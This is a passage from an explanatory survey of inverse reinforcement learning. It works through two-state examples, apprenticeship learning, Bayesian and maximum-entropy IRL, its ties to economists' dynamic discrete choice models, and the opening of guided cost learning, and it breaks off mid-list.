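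Transfer is the stronger argument for learning a reward. Suppose someone swaps the two actions in the two-state world, so that action 1 now leads to L and action 2 to R. A clone that learned to always choose action 1 collects 1 if it starts in R, and then nothing. An agent that has the reward for "be in R" and knows about the swap chooses action 2 and collects 10. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that much smaller changes, such as a little more noise in the transitions, can make a policy useless while the reward stays valid. The argument assumes that the agent has the right reward, and demonstrations in the old world may not be enough to find it.

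### Which rewards make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell first considered an observer who knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's whole policy, and who assumes that the policy is optimal. They worked out exactly which reward functions would make it optimal.

Let the reward depend only on the state, and write the rewards of all states as a column of numbers $R$. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ the matrix for an agent that takes action $a$ in every state. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next. This is the Bellman equation, and for all states together it reads

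$$V = R + \gamma P_\pi V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R.$$

The inverse exists because $\gamma$ is less than 1. Now compare the demonstrator's action with an alternative $a$ that the agent takes once before returning to $\pi$. The Q-values are $R + \gamma P_\pi V$ and $R + \gamma P_a V$. The policy is optimal exactly when no alternative has a higher Q-value in any state. The term $R$ appears on both sides and cancels, as does the factor $\gamma$ if it isn't zero, which leaves $P_\pi V \ge P_a V$ in every state. Substituting the formula for $V$ gives the theorem:

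$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{in every state, for every action } a.$$

Choi and Kim give the corresponding condition for rewards that also depend on the action. The immediate rewards then don't cancel, so the inequality has an extra term for their difference.

In the two-state world, suppose the demonstrator always takes action 1. With the states in the order L, R and a discount of 0.9,

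$$P_\pi - P_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I-0.9P_\pi)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 9\\ 0 & 10\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second matrix contains the discounted time the demonstrator spends in each state, as in the earlier table of successor features. Multiplying the two matrices gives $(-1,\ 1)$ in both rows, so the theorem requires only that

$$r_R \ge r_L.$$

Even an observer who knows the dynamics exactly and has seen what the demonstrator does in every state can conclude only that state R is at least as good as state L. The behaviour is consistent with a reward for being in R, with rewards of 100 in L and 101 in R, and with zero reward in both states. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. All-zero rewards satisfy the theorem in every world, whatever the demonstrator does, because they make every policy optimal.

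### Choosing one reward from many

Each condition in the theorem is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, so a computer can search the remaining candidates efficiently. It needs some standard for preferring one candidate to another, and Ng and Russell proposed two. A good candidate should make the demonstrator's action clearly better than the next best one, and it should use small rewards in few states. Together these give the problem

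$$\max_R \;\sum_s \Big[Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)) - \max_{a\ne\pi(s)} Q^\pi(s,a)\Big] \;-\; \lambda\sum_s |R(s)|,$$

subject to the theorem's inequalities and to a limit on the size of each reward. Without that limit, a program could double the margin in the brackets just by doubling all the rewards. The penalty weight $\lambda$ favours simple answers. Since the Q-values are linear in $R$, the whole problem is a linear program, a type that standard software solves quickly even with many states.

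In the two-state world, the margin is $0.9\,(r_R - r_L)$ in each state. If rewards must lie between $-1$ and 1, the program therefore maximises

$$1.8\,(r_R - r_L) - \lambda\,(|r_L| + |r_R|).$$

For any $\lambda$ below 1.8, the inferred reward is $-1$ in L and 1 in R. Above 1.8, the penalty outweighs the margin and the inferred reward is zero everywhere. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an online walkthrough of the paper, puts the best $\lambda$ just below this kind of critical value. Neither inferred reward matches the original of 0 in L and 1 in R. The first leads to the right behaviour, but its size comes entirely from the limit the user set.

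Ng and Russell described the two preferences as heuristics. Choi and Kim replaced the margin over the next best action with the sum of the margins over all alternatives, because they found that the original margin could fail when a problem has several optimal policies.

An observer rarely knows the demonstrator's whole policy, and a table of rewards can't cover infinitely many states. Ng and Russell therefore wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features and estimated the demonstrator's value by averaging over recorded trajectories. Their algorithm starts with a list containing one random policy. It looks for weights between $-1$ and 1 under which the demonstrator does better than the policies on the list, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. If the demonstrator does worse than a policy on the list, the shortfall counts double, a factor Ng and Russell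 chose by rule of thumb.

They tested the algorithms on simple problems with finite or continuous state spaces. In one, described in The Gradient, only a single state carried a reward, and raising $\lambda$ made the estimated reward simpler. The method worked in these small demonstrations, but it required the observer to know the dynamics and the demonstrator to be optimal. The algorithms also assumed that the agent sees the full state, which left out the part of Russell's problem concerning what the agent can sense. Choi and Kim later extended them to agents with partial information.

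### Matching the demonstrator instead

Abbeel and Ng considered an observer who wants a machine to perform the task and has no interest in the reward for its own sake. Their example was motorway driving. They wrote that they could both drive, but that neither could confidently say how to weigh a safe distance against speed, lane changes and everything else a driver cares about.

They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, $R^*(s) = w^*\cdot\phi(s)$, where each feature lies between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. A policy's feature expectations, $\mu(\pi)$, are the expected discounted totals of the features it collects. They are the successor features described earlier, averaged over the starting states and the policy's own first actions, so the policy's expected return is $w^*\cdot\mu(\pi)$. The learner doesn't know $w^*$, but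 it can estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations, $\mu_E$, by summing the discounted features in each recording and averaging across recordings.

Suppose the learner finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose feature expectations are within a distance $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's. The difference between their returns under the true reward is

$$|w^*\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi) - w^*\cdot\mu_E| \;\le\; \|w^*\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; 1\cdot\epsilon.$$

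The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. The second holds because weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1 form a vector of length at most 1. The argument applies to every such $w^*$, so the learner doesn't need to identify the true one.

It remains to find a policy that matches. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm goes round a loop:

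1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin $t$.
3. If $t$ is at most $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward $w\cdot\phi(s)$. Compute its feature expectations, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

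Geometrically, each policy is a point in $k$-dimensional space, and so is the demonstrator. Step 2 finds the direction that best separates the demonstrator's point from the others, and step 4 finds the policy that lies furthest in that direction. Step 2 is a quadratic program, but Abbeel and Ng also give a variant that uses only projections onto lines instead.

In the two-state world with the features "is in L" and "is in R", a demonstrator who starts in L and always takes action 1 has feature expectations $\mu_E=(1,9)$. Suppose the learner's first policy is to stay in L, which gives $\mu=(10,0)$. The best separating weights are about $-0.71$ for L and 0.71 for R, with a margin of 12.7. The best policy for these weights always takes action 1, so its feature expectations match the demonstrator's. The margin is now zero, and the loop ends after one round. Under the true reward for "be in R",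 the learner earns 9, the same as the demonstrator, even though its weights are not the true ones.

Often no single policy on the list is close enough, but a mixture is. Suppose the demonstrator tosses a coin at the start of each run, then either goes to R for good or stays in L. The average is $\mu_E=(5.5,\,4.5)$. A learner that starts with "always action 1" finds "always action 2" in the next round. The demonstrator's point lies exactly halfway between these two, so no weights separate it from both, and the loop ends. The learner can then toss a coin too, choosing one of the policies at the start of each run and keeping to it. In general, a second quadratic program finds the right odds. (Alternatively, a person can look through the policies on the list and pick one.)

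If the task was "be in R", both the learner and this demonstrator earn 4.5, half the maximum possible from L. The guarantee is only that the learner does about as well as the demonstrator, even if the demonstrator does poorly. Later methods tried to account for demonstrators' mistakes.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after at most

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)$$

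rounds. The proof shows that, while the distance to the demonstrator is still more than $\epsilon$, each round cuts it by at least a fixed proportion. A second result gives a number of recorded trajectories that is enough for the guarantee to hold with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

Both formulas depend on the number of features but not the number of states, so a larger world doesn't need more demonstrations if its reward can be described with few features. If the reward isn't quite a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in approximating it as one.

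### A grid and a motorway

Abbeel and Ng's grid had 128 squares on each side and was divided into 64 regions. The agent could move in four directions, but 30 per cent of its attempts resulted in a random move instead. Each region had one feature, and about one region in ten carried a reward. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy.

They compared apprenticeship learning with three ways of copying the demonstrator. One repeated the demonstrator's action in any square that appeared in the recordings and acted at random elsewhere. The other two learned one rule for each region, either to take the demonstrator's most common action there or to choose actions at random with the demonstrator's frequencies. Apprenticeship learning came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few recorded trajectories. The first copying method needed far more, and the other two never reached that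 level because the best action can differ between squares in the same region. For a discount of 0.99, a tolerated loss of a tenth of the maximum return and a 5 per cent risk of failure, the formula above gives about 100,000 trajectories, so it is very conservative here.

The comparison favours apprenticeship learning in two ways. The learner had the exact transition probabilities, so it could plan a route from squares that the demonstrator never visited, while the copying methods had only the recordings. The features also matched the regions from which Abbeel and Ng had built the true reward. When they gave the learner the list of regions that had rewards, but not the sizes of those rewards, it needed even fewer demonstrations.

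The second experiment had no true reward. One of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. The car always moved faster than the traffic, at 25 metres per second, and could use three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded its lane or side of the road and its distance from the nearest car in the same lane. After 30 rounds, the researchers looked at the resulting policies and picked one for each style.

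| Style | Time in collision: driver, learner | Time in right lane: driver, learner | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0%, 0.01% | 59.8%, 60.4% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7%, 13.3% | 47.0%, 57.6% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0%, 0% | 70.6%, 74.5% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0%, 5.7% | 29.1%, 26.7% | 0.108 |
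| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0%, 5.4% | 0%, 0% | 0.009 |

Abbeel and Ng judged that the learner reproduced every style, and the measurements mostly support this. The learner inferred how bad a crash is compared with a lane change from two minutes, or three kilometres, of driving, so nobody had to decide this by hand. Many hand-written driving rewards got that balance wrong. According to Arora and Doshi, the approach became widely known through a later project in which a remotely controlled helicopter learned advanced manoeuvres from an expert pilot, with a reward built from 24 features.

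Three kilometres of driving can't establish how rare a crash should be. The simulator took ten samples per second, so the 0.01 per cent in the first row means roughly one sample in collision for every 25 kilometres. The guarantee is weak here too, because it limits the loss to $\epsilon$ on a scale where the sizes of all the weights add up to at most 1. If a crash matters a hundred thousand times more than anything else, its weight takes up nearly the whole scale, and $\epsilon$ has to be extremely small before the guarantee rules out a crash rate that a human driver would find unacceptable.

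### When the task changes

Apprenticeship learning uses IRL but doesn't need to estimate what the demonstrator wants, because the weights in each round only have to separate the demonstrator from the policies found so far. With the coin-tossing demonstrator, the only weights that reach the final margin of zero are equal for L and R, so they give no information about either state. On the motorway, the driver in the first row preferred the middle lane to the left one, but the learned weights for the two were almost the same, at 0.0078 and 0.0077.

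For imitation this doesn't matter, and it even helps, because success no longer depends on choosing the one true reward from an infinite set. Arora and Doshi similarly recommend judging IRL methods by comparing the value of the learned policy with that of the expert's under the true reward. Abbeel and Ng's inequality bounds this difference, though nobody knows the true reward outside of experiments. Comparing the inferred reward with the true one is misleading, since very different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Counting the states in which the two policies differ is also misleading, because one wrong action in a critical state can ruin the task.

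The inequality holds only in the world where the demonstrations took place and for the reward that the demonstrator had there. Suppose the two-state world gets a third state, an exit with a reward of 0 forever, and someone locks the door to R while the agent is in L. The agent can stay in L or leave. Under the learned weights, staying gives a reward of −0.71 at every step, so the agent leaves at once. But the demonstrator's true rewards might have been 1 in L and 2 in R, which also satisfy $r_R \ge r_L$ and produce the same demonstrations. Staying in L would then be worth 10, which the agent gives up by leaving. The reward was supposed to transfer to new situations, but the learned weights fail as soon as the agent has a choice that the demonstrator never faced.

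A demonstration in the new world would help, but more demonstrations in the original world wouldn't, because the demonstrator would do the same thing each time. Jiang and Singh helped to introduce a repeated version of the problem in 2017, in which an agent acts for a person in one task after another. Whenever the agent surprises the person by acting worse than they would have, it receives a demonstration of what they wanted. The goal is to keep the number of surprises small.

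## Demonstrators who make mistakes, 2007–2010

The first IRL methods looked for rewards under which the demonstrator acts optimally, and a single mistake can make that search fail. Suppose a demonstrator in the two-state world takes action 1 in 999 moves and action 2 in one. If every move has to be optimal, the 999 moves require $r_R \ge r_L$ and the other requires $r_L \ge r_R$, so the two rewards must be equal. Equal rewards make every policy optimal, even though 999 of the 1,000 moves suggest that the demonstrator prefers R.

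Abbeel and Ng's feature matching tolerates a demonstrator's mistakes but doesn't determine how the learner should behave. If a demonstrator starts in L and chooses action 1 with probability 0.9 at every step, the feature expectations are 1.9 for L and 8.1 for R. An agent that waits in L for one step, then goes to R and stays there, has the same feature expectations. So does an agent that goes straight to R in nine runs out of ten and never leaves L in the tenth, and Abbeel and Ng's loop can end with this last behaviour. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected that with imperfect demonstrations many mixtures of policies match the features, and the method has no rule for choosing among them.

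Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich had proposed another fix in 2006, called maximum margin planning. It looks for a reward under which the demonstrated route scores higher than every alternative, by a larger margin the more the alternative differs from it. It allows exceptions but penalizes them. According to a survey by Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, this works well when one reward is clearly better than the others. When demonstrations are imperfect, there is often no such reward.

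### A probability for every reward

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) allowed for demonstrators who make mistakes and replaced the search for a single reward function with a probability distribution over reward functions. The observer starts with a prior $P(R)$ and updates it with each recorded action. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha Q^*)$, where $Q^*$ is the action's Q-value if all later choices are optimal. Such a demonstrator is soft-optimal, meaning that it makes mistakes but worse ones are less likely. The parameter $\alpha$ represents the observer's confidence in the demonstrator. At $\alpha=0$ the choices are random, and as $\alpha$ grows they approach optimal.

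If the demonstrator keeps to one policy throughout, the probabilities of the separate moves multiply, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior for a record $D$ of states and actions:

$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R)\,\prod_i \frac{\exp\big(\alpha\,Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(\alpha\,Q^*(s_i,b;R)\big)}.$$

(The paper's own formula treats the denominator as a constant, although it depends on $R$. Without it, adding 1 to every reward would raise every Q-value by 10 at a discount of 0.9, and the posterior would favour the higher rewards whatever the demonstrator did.)

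Suppose an observer of the two-state world starts by considering three rewards equally likely, sets $\alpha=1$, and sees ten moves, nine of them action 1.

| Candidate reward | Chance of action 1 at each move | Could all ten moves be optimal? | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in R, 0 in L | 71% | no | 93.1% |
| 0 in both | 50% | yes | 6.8% |
| 1 in L, 0 in R | 29% | no | 0.1% |

An observer who assumed that the demonstrator always acts optimally would have kept only the middle row. The Bayesian observer allows for one mistake in ten and concludes that the demonstrator probably wants to be in R.

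A real problem has too many possible reward functions to list, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from the posterior. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts at a random reward function on a grid and proposes a small step to a neighbouring one. It always accepts a step to a more probable reward, and accepts a step to a less probable one with probability equal to the ratio of the two posteriors. Over a long walk, the time it spends at each reward becomes proportional to that reward's posterior probability. Each step needs the optimal Q-values for a new reward, which would normally mean solving the decision problem again. PolicyWalk avoids most of this work by keeping the current best policy and updating it only when the new reward makes some other action better. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that the walk converges quickly with a uniform prior, but the proof assumes that the largest allowed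 reward shrinks as the number of states grows. With $\alpha$ fixed, this amounts to assuming that the demonstrator chooses almost at random.

The posterior can represent a tie between explanations. In one of Ramachandran and Amir's examples, the demonstrator keeps returning to a state from which the next move leads at random to the same state or to one of two others. The demonstrator may value that state, or may be using it to reach one of the other two. The posterior can keep all three explanations until more evidence arrives, instead of reducing them to a single estimate. It can also combine records from several demonstrators, and the prior can include what the observer already knows. For an adventure game, Ramachandran and Amir built a prior in which similar situations tend to have similar rewards, since it hardly matters whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure.

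A machine that has to act still needs one policy. As in inverse reward design, the policy that does best on average is the optimal one for the reward averaged over the posterior. The most probable reward is a less reliable guide, because a posterior with several peaks may have its highest one far from most of the probability. Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's linear program returns the most probable reward when the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy, the policy is optimal, and the prior is a Laplace distribution, which favours rewards near zero and corresponds to the program's penalty $\lambda$ on large rewards.

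The main experiment tested the Bayesian method on randomly generated worlds of 10 to 1,000 states, with two deliberately imperfect demonstrators. One had stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method's mean reward estimate was substantially closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's estimate, and its policy lost less return. Neither demonstrator chose actions by the exponential rule that the method assumes, so the method tolerates some error in its model of mistakes.

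### The least committed explanation

Ziebart and colleagues kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the demonstrator's features. Among the behaviours that meet it, they chose the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Any less even distribution would favour some trajectories without support from the features. The physicist Edwin Jaynes had proposed this principle of maximum entropy in 1957.

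Suppose first that actions have certain outcomes. Let $f_\tau$ be the feature totals of trajectory $\tau$, and $\tilde f$ the demonstrator's average totals. The problem is

$$\max_P\; -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,f_\tau=\tilde f,\qquad \sum_\tau P(\tau)=1.$$

The standard method for such problems attaches a multiplier to each constraint: a list of numbers $\theta$ for the features, and one number $\eta$ for the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

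$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta\cdot f_\tau + \eta = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\tau)=\frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f_\tau)}{Z(\theta)}.$$

The normalising constant $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $\exp(\theta\cdot f_\tau)$ over all trajectories. The derivation doesn't start by assuming a reward, but the multipliers $\theta$ act as reward weights, because $\theta\cdot f_\tau$ is a weighted sum of the trajectory's features and therefore its total reward. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable, and a trajectory whose reward is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

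It remains to find $\theta$. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is $\theta\cdot\tilde f-\log Z(\theta)$. Differentiating $\log Z$ gives the feature totals that the model expects, so

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,f_\tau .$$

The gradient is the observed features minus the expected ones. If the demonstrator spends more time on motorways than the model predicts, the weight on motorways increases. The function has no local maxima below the global one, so following the gradient in small steps leads to the best fit. There, the observed and expected features match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about the learner's return holds again.

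### Two passes instead of a billion paths

The expected features are a sum over all trajectories, and two actions per step give over a billion 30-step trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards and then forwards through time.

Suppose an agent starts in L in the two-state world and makes two moves, without discounting. The current reward guess is $r_L=0$ and $r_R=\ln 2$, so each visit to R doubles a trajectory's weight. The backward pass gives each state a number $z$, the total weight of all the ways to continue from it. With no moves left, $z$ is 1 for L and 2 for R. With one move left, the agent can go to either state, so the backward pass adds these two values to get $1+2=3$, then multiplies by the current state's weight, which gives 3 for L and 6 for R. With two moves left, $z$ for L is $3+6=9$. This is $Z$, and it equals the sum of the weights of the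 four possible trajectories, $1+2+2+4$.

These numbers also give the policy. At the first move, action 1 leads to R and has 6 of the total weight of 9, so its probability is two thirds. The same calculation gives two thirds at the second move. The forward pass starts with the agent in L and uses these probabilities to compute how likely the agent is to be in each state after each move. The probability of being in R is two thirds after both moves, so the expected number of visits to R is 1.33.

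A demonstrator who takes action 1 nine times in ten would average 1.8 visits to R. The gradient for R is therefore $1.8-1.33=0.47$, and the learner raises $r_R$. It stops when R has nine times the weight of L, at $r_R=\ln 9\approx 2.20$. The computation grows in proportion to the number of moves, even though the number of trajectories doubles with each move.

The algorithm in the 2008 paper is a little cruder than this example, because it uses a long fixed horizon and the same action probabilities at every step. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the published versions compute the expected counts only approximately. Ziebart confirmed this to them. Their exact version recovered rewards better in experiments.

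### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues wanted to learn what drivers care about when they choose a route. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their model of the road network had over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 transitions at junctions. They described each route with 22 features, which counted the miles on each type of road and the turns of each kind. The destination was an end state that added no further penalty, so trips to different places could share a single set of weights.

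They split the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the rest for training and the other 7,403 trips for testing. Each method predicted the route from the start and the destination.

| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
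| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action model, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action-by-action model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Rawat and Rust (2026), in the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the result as nearly 80 per cent of paths predicted correctly, but that figure is the share of distance predicted correctly. Most of the improvement over the fastest route comes from learning the drivers' preferences by any method, and maximum entropy predicts about one percentage point more of the distance than the best rival. Its advantage is clearer in the average log-probability of the drivers' routes, which was −6.85, compared with −7.91 for the action-by-action model. This difference makes a typical route almost three times as probable under maximum entropy.

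The action-by-action model uses the same exponential rule as Bayesian IRL. Ziebart and colleagues object on theoretical grounds that this rule can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. At the first junction the driver sees two equally good actions, so the rule gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each. The split can be different on the way back. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. That isn't always more realistic. If the two overlapping routes differ only in which side of a small park they pass, most drivers would probably regard them as one.

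Because the method assigns probabilities to whole routes, it can also infer a driver's destination from part of a trip. A companion study, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), used it to predict a driver's next turn, route and destination. A driver heading west is unlikely to be going somewhere in the east, because the learned model gives such a detour a low probability.

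### When outcomes are random

The road network suited the method because a driver's choice of turn determines which road comes next. When transitions are random, a trajectory depends on chance as well as choice. For this case, the 2008 paper used an approximation that multiplies $\exp(\theta\cdot f_\tau)$ by the probability of the transitions along the trajectory, which assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour.

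The formula can go wrong when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a gamble gives 3 or −3 with equal probability, averaging 0. The safe action has weight $e^1\approx 2.7$. The gamble has weight $0.5\,e^3+0.5\,e^{-3}\approx 10.1$, almost all of it from the lucky outcome. The formula predicts that people gamble 79 per cent of the time and that 99.8 per cent of those gambles succeed, as if the gambler could choose the outcome. An observer who fits this model to people who sensibly avoid the gamble will infer the wrong rewards.

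Snoswell and colleagues later rigorously derived the approximation as the distribution that matches the features while staying as close as possible to the one the dynamics alone would produce. Their derivation explains where the formula comes from, but it doesn't remove the gambler's implausible luck.

*Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2009) began to extend the model to random dynamics, and in 2010 Ziebart provided the lasting solution, maximum causal entropy. Maximum causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, each of which may depend on earlier events but not later ones. As Osa and colleagues explain, the older version also rewarded the agent for randomness in the world, which could draw a learned policy towards unpredictable places.

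The learner now maximises

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

among policies that match the demonstrator's discounted features. The solution satisfies the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a),$$

with the policy $\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)$. The ordinary Bellman equation for an optimal agent has the largest Q-value where this one has the logarithm of a sum. That logarithm is never below the largest Q-value, and never above it by more than the logarithm of the number of actions. The average over next states now comes before the exponential, so lucky outcomes no longer dominate. In the example, the Q-values are 1 for the safe action and 0 for the gamble, and the predicted share of gambles falls to 27 per cent.

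The temperature $\sigma$ controls how random the agent's choices are. It divides the Q-values inside the exponential and multiplies the logarithm outside. When $\sigma$ is near zero, the agent chooses almost optimally. The equations above use $\sigma = 1$.

### What a slip reveals

In the two-state world, both states offer the same next moves, so $V(R)$ and $V(L)$ differ only by $r_R-r_L$. Action 1 leads to R and action 2 to L, one step later, which gives the same gap in either state:

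$$Q(s,1)-Q(s,2)=0.9\,(r_R-r_L).$$

Suppose a demonstrator takes action 1 nine times in ten. The odds of 9 to 1 mean a gap of $\ln 9\approx 2.20$, so $r_R-r_L=2.20/0.9\approx 2.44$. The two-move example above gave 2.20 because it had no discount. (Bayesian IRL with $\alpha=1$ assigns the same probabilities to the moves here, but in larger worlds its hard Q-values and these soft ones generally differ.)

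The perfect demonstrator revealed only that $r_R\ge r_L$. A demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes also reveals the size of the difference, because they make a mistake less often the more reward it loses. If they chose action 1 in 71 per cent of moves, the estimated difference would be 1, and at 99 per cent it would be 5.1. If they never make a mistake, a larger difference always makes the recorded moves more probable, so a prior or a penalty on large weights is needed to keep the estimate finite.

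The observer can't determine the level of the rewards, because adding a constant to both raises every Q-value equally. Rewards of 0 in L and 2.44 in R produce the same choices as 100 and 102.44. The observer also has to assume the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the same slips would mean a difference of 4.88, so the observer can't distinguish a careless person facing a large difference in reward from a careful person facing a small one. Finally, the calculation assumes that people make a mistake less often the more reward it loses, so it fails for someone who makes the same serious mistake every time.

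### The economists' version

Economists had been using the same equations for two decades. In 1987 John Rust extended a standard model of one-off choices to sequences of decisions, an approach known as dynamic discrete choice. The decision-maker in his model never makes a mistake. Before each choice, every action $a$ receives a taste shock $\varepsilon(a)$, a private and temporary reason for or against it, and the decision-maker takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$. The choices look random to an observer who can't see the shocks.

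Rust assumed that the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two such shocks has a simple distribution, and with two actions it gives

$$P(\text{action }1)=P\big(\varepsilon(2)-\varepsilon(1)<Q(s,1)-Q(s,2)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q(s,1)-Q(s,2))}}.$$

This is the soft-optimal rule at temperature 1. If the shocks average zero, the expected value of the best action is $\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$, which gives the soft Bellman equation. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with matching scales the two models give the same Q-values, policy and distribution of trajectories, so no amount of data on states and actions can tell them apart.

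The accounts differ in what they imply about the demonstrator. In the Bayesian account, the person in the two-state world makes an error when taking action 2, and a machine acting for that person should always take action 1. In Rust's account, the person had a good reason that the observer missed, so a machine that always took action 1 would leave the person worse off by an average of $\ln 10-\ln 9\approx 0.1$ per decision. Rawat and Rust also question the entropy account, in which people would have to value randomness for its own sake. They point to an alternative derivation by Matějka and McKay for a single choice, in which a person who must spend effort to learn about the options can end up following the same exponential rule.

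Economists mainly use the inferred preferences to predict what people would do, and how well off they would be, under untried policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under that tax and simulated alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon emissions. In machine learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm usually uses the inferred reward to train a robot or a program to do the task.

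The computations are also similar. Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm adjusts the reward in an outer loop to make the data more probable, and solves the soft Bellman equation in an inner loop for every trial reward. Causal entropy IRL does the same but derives the gradient differently. In 1993 Hotz and Miller avoided this repeated solving for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. They estimate the choice probabilities directly from the data, then compute the discounted feature totals that follow each action, plus a correction for the shocks, only once. The feature totals are the successor features of the observed policy.

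As first designed, all these methods need a set of states small enough to enumerate and a good model of the transitions. A robot arm with continuous movements has neither, so later methods use neural networks and sampled trajectories to estimate the normalising constant.

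## Neural-network rewards learned from demonstrations, 2016–2026

Two obstacles still kept IRL from being used on most robots. Someone had to choose the features of the reward, and these could be very specific. One table-tennis project included the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow. Most methods also had to solve a full decision problem after every change to the reward, which is hard to do even once for a real arm that handles unfamiliar objects. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) addressed both problems. It replaced the weighted features with a neural network that maps the robot's state to a reward, and it improved the policy a little between reward updates instead of solving the whole problem each time.

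### A reward and a policy trained together

Guided cost learning keeps the maximum entropy model, in which a trajectory $\tau$ has probability $\exp(R_\theta(\tau))/Z(\theta)$. Here $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the total reward that the network, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the trajectory. (Finn and colleagues write it as a cost, with the sign reversed.) The normalising constant $Z$ now covers every movement the arm could make, so nobody can compute it exactly. A program can estimate it by drawing trajectories from some other distribution $q$ and correcting for how often $q$ produces each one:

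$$Z(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\left[\frac{\exp(R_\theta(\tau))}{q(\tau)}\right].$$

The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on $q$. In the earlier two-move example, the four trajectories from L had weights 1, 2, 2 and 4, so $Z$ was 9. If $q$ picks each trajectory with probability one quarter, a single sample gives an estimate of 4, 8 or 16. If $q$ picks trajectories in proportion to their weights, every sample gives exactly 9. The choice of $q$ matters much more for a robot. Random movements almost never put a dish in a rack, so estimates based on them miss the trajectories with nearly all the weight.

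The ideal sampler is therefore the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, which the robot needs to learn anyway. The algorithm trains the two together:

1. The robot tries its current policy a few times (five times per round in the simulated tests).
2. The program changes the reward to favour the demonstrations over all the samples collected so far. The gradient is the average over the demonstrations minus a weighted average over the samples, as before, with the network's derivatives in place of the features.
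3. The policy takes a limited step towards higher reward, using a simple model of the dynamics fitted to the latest attempts.

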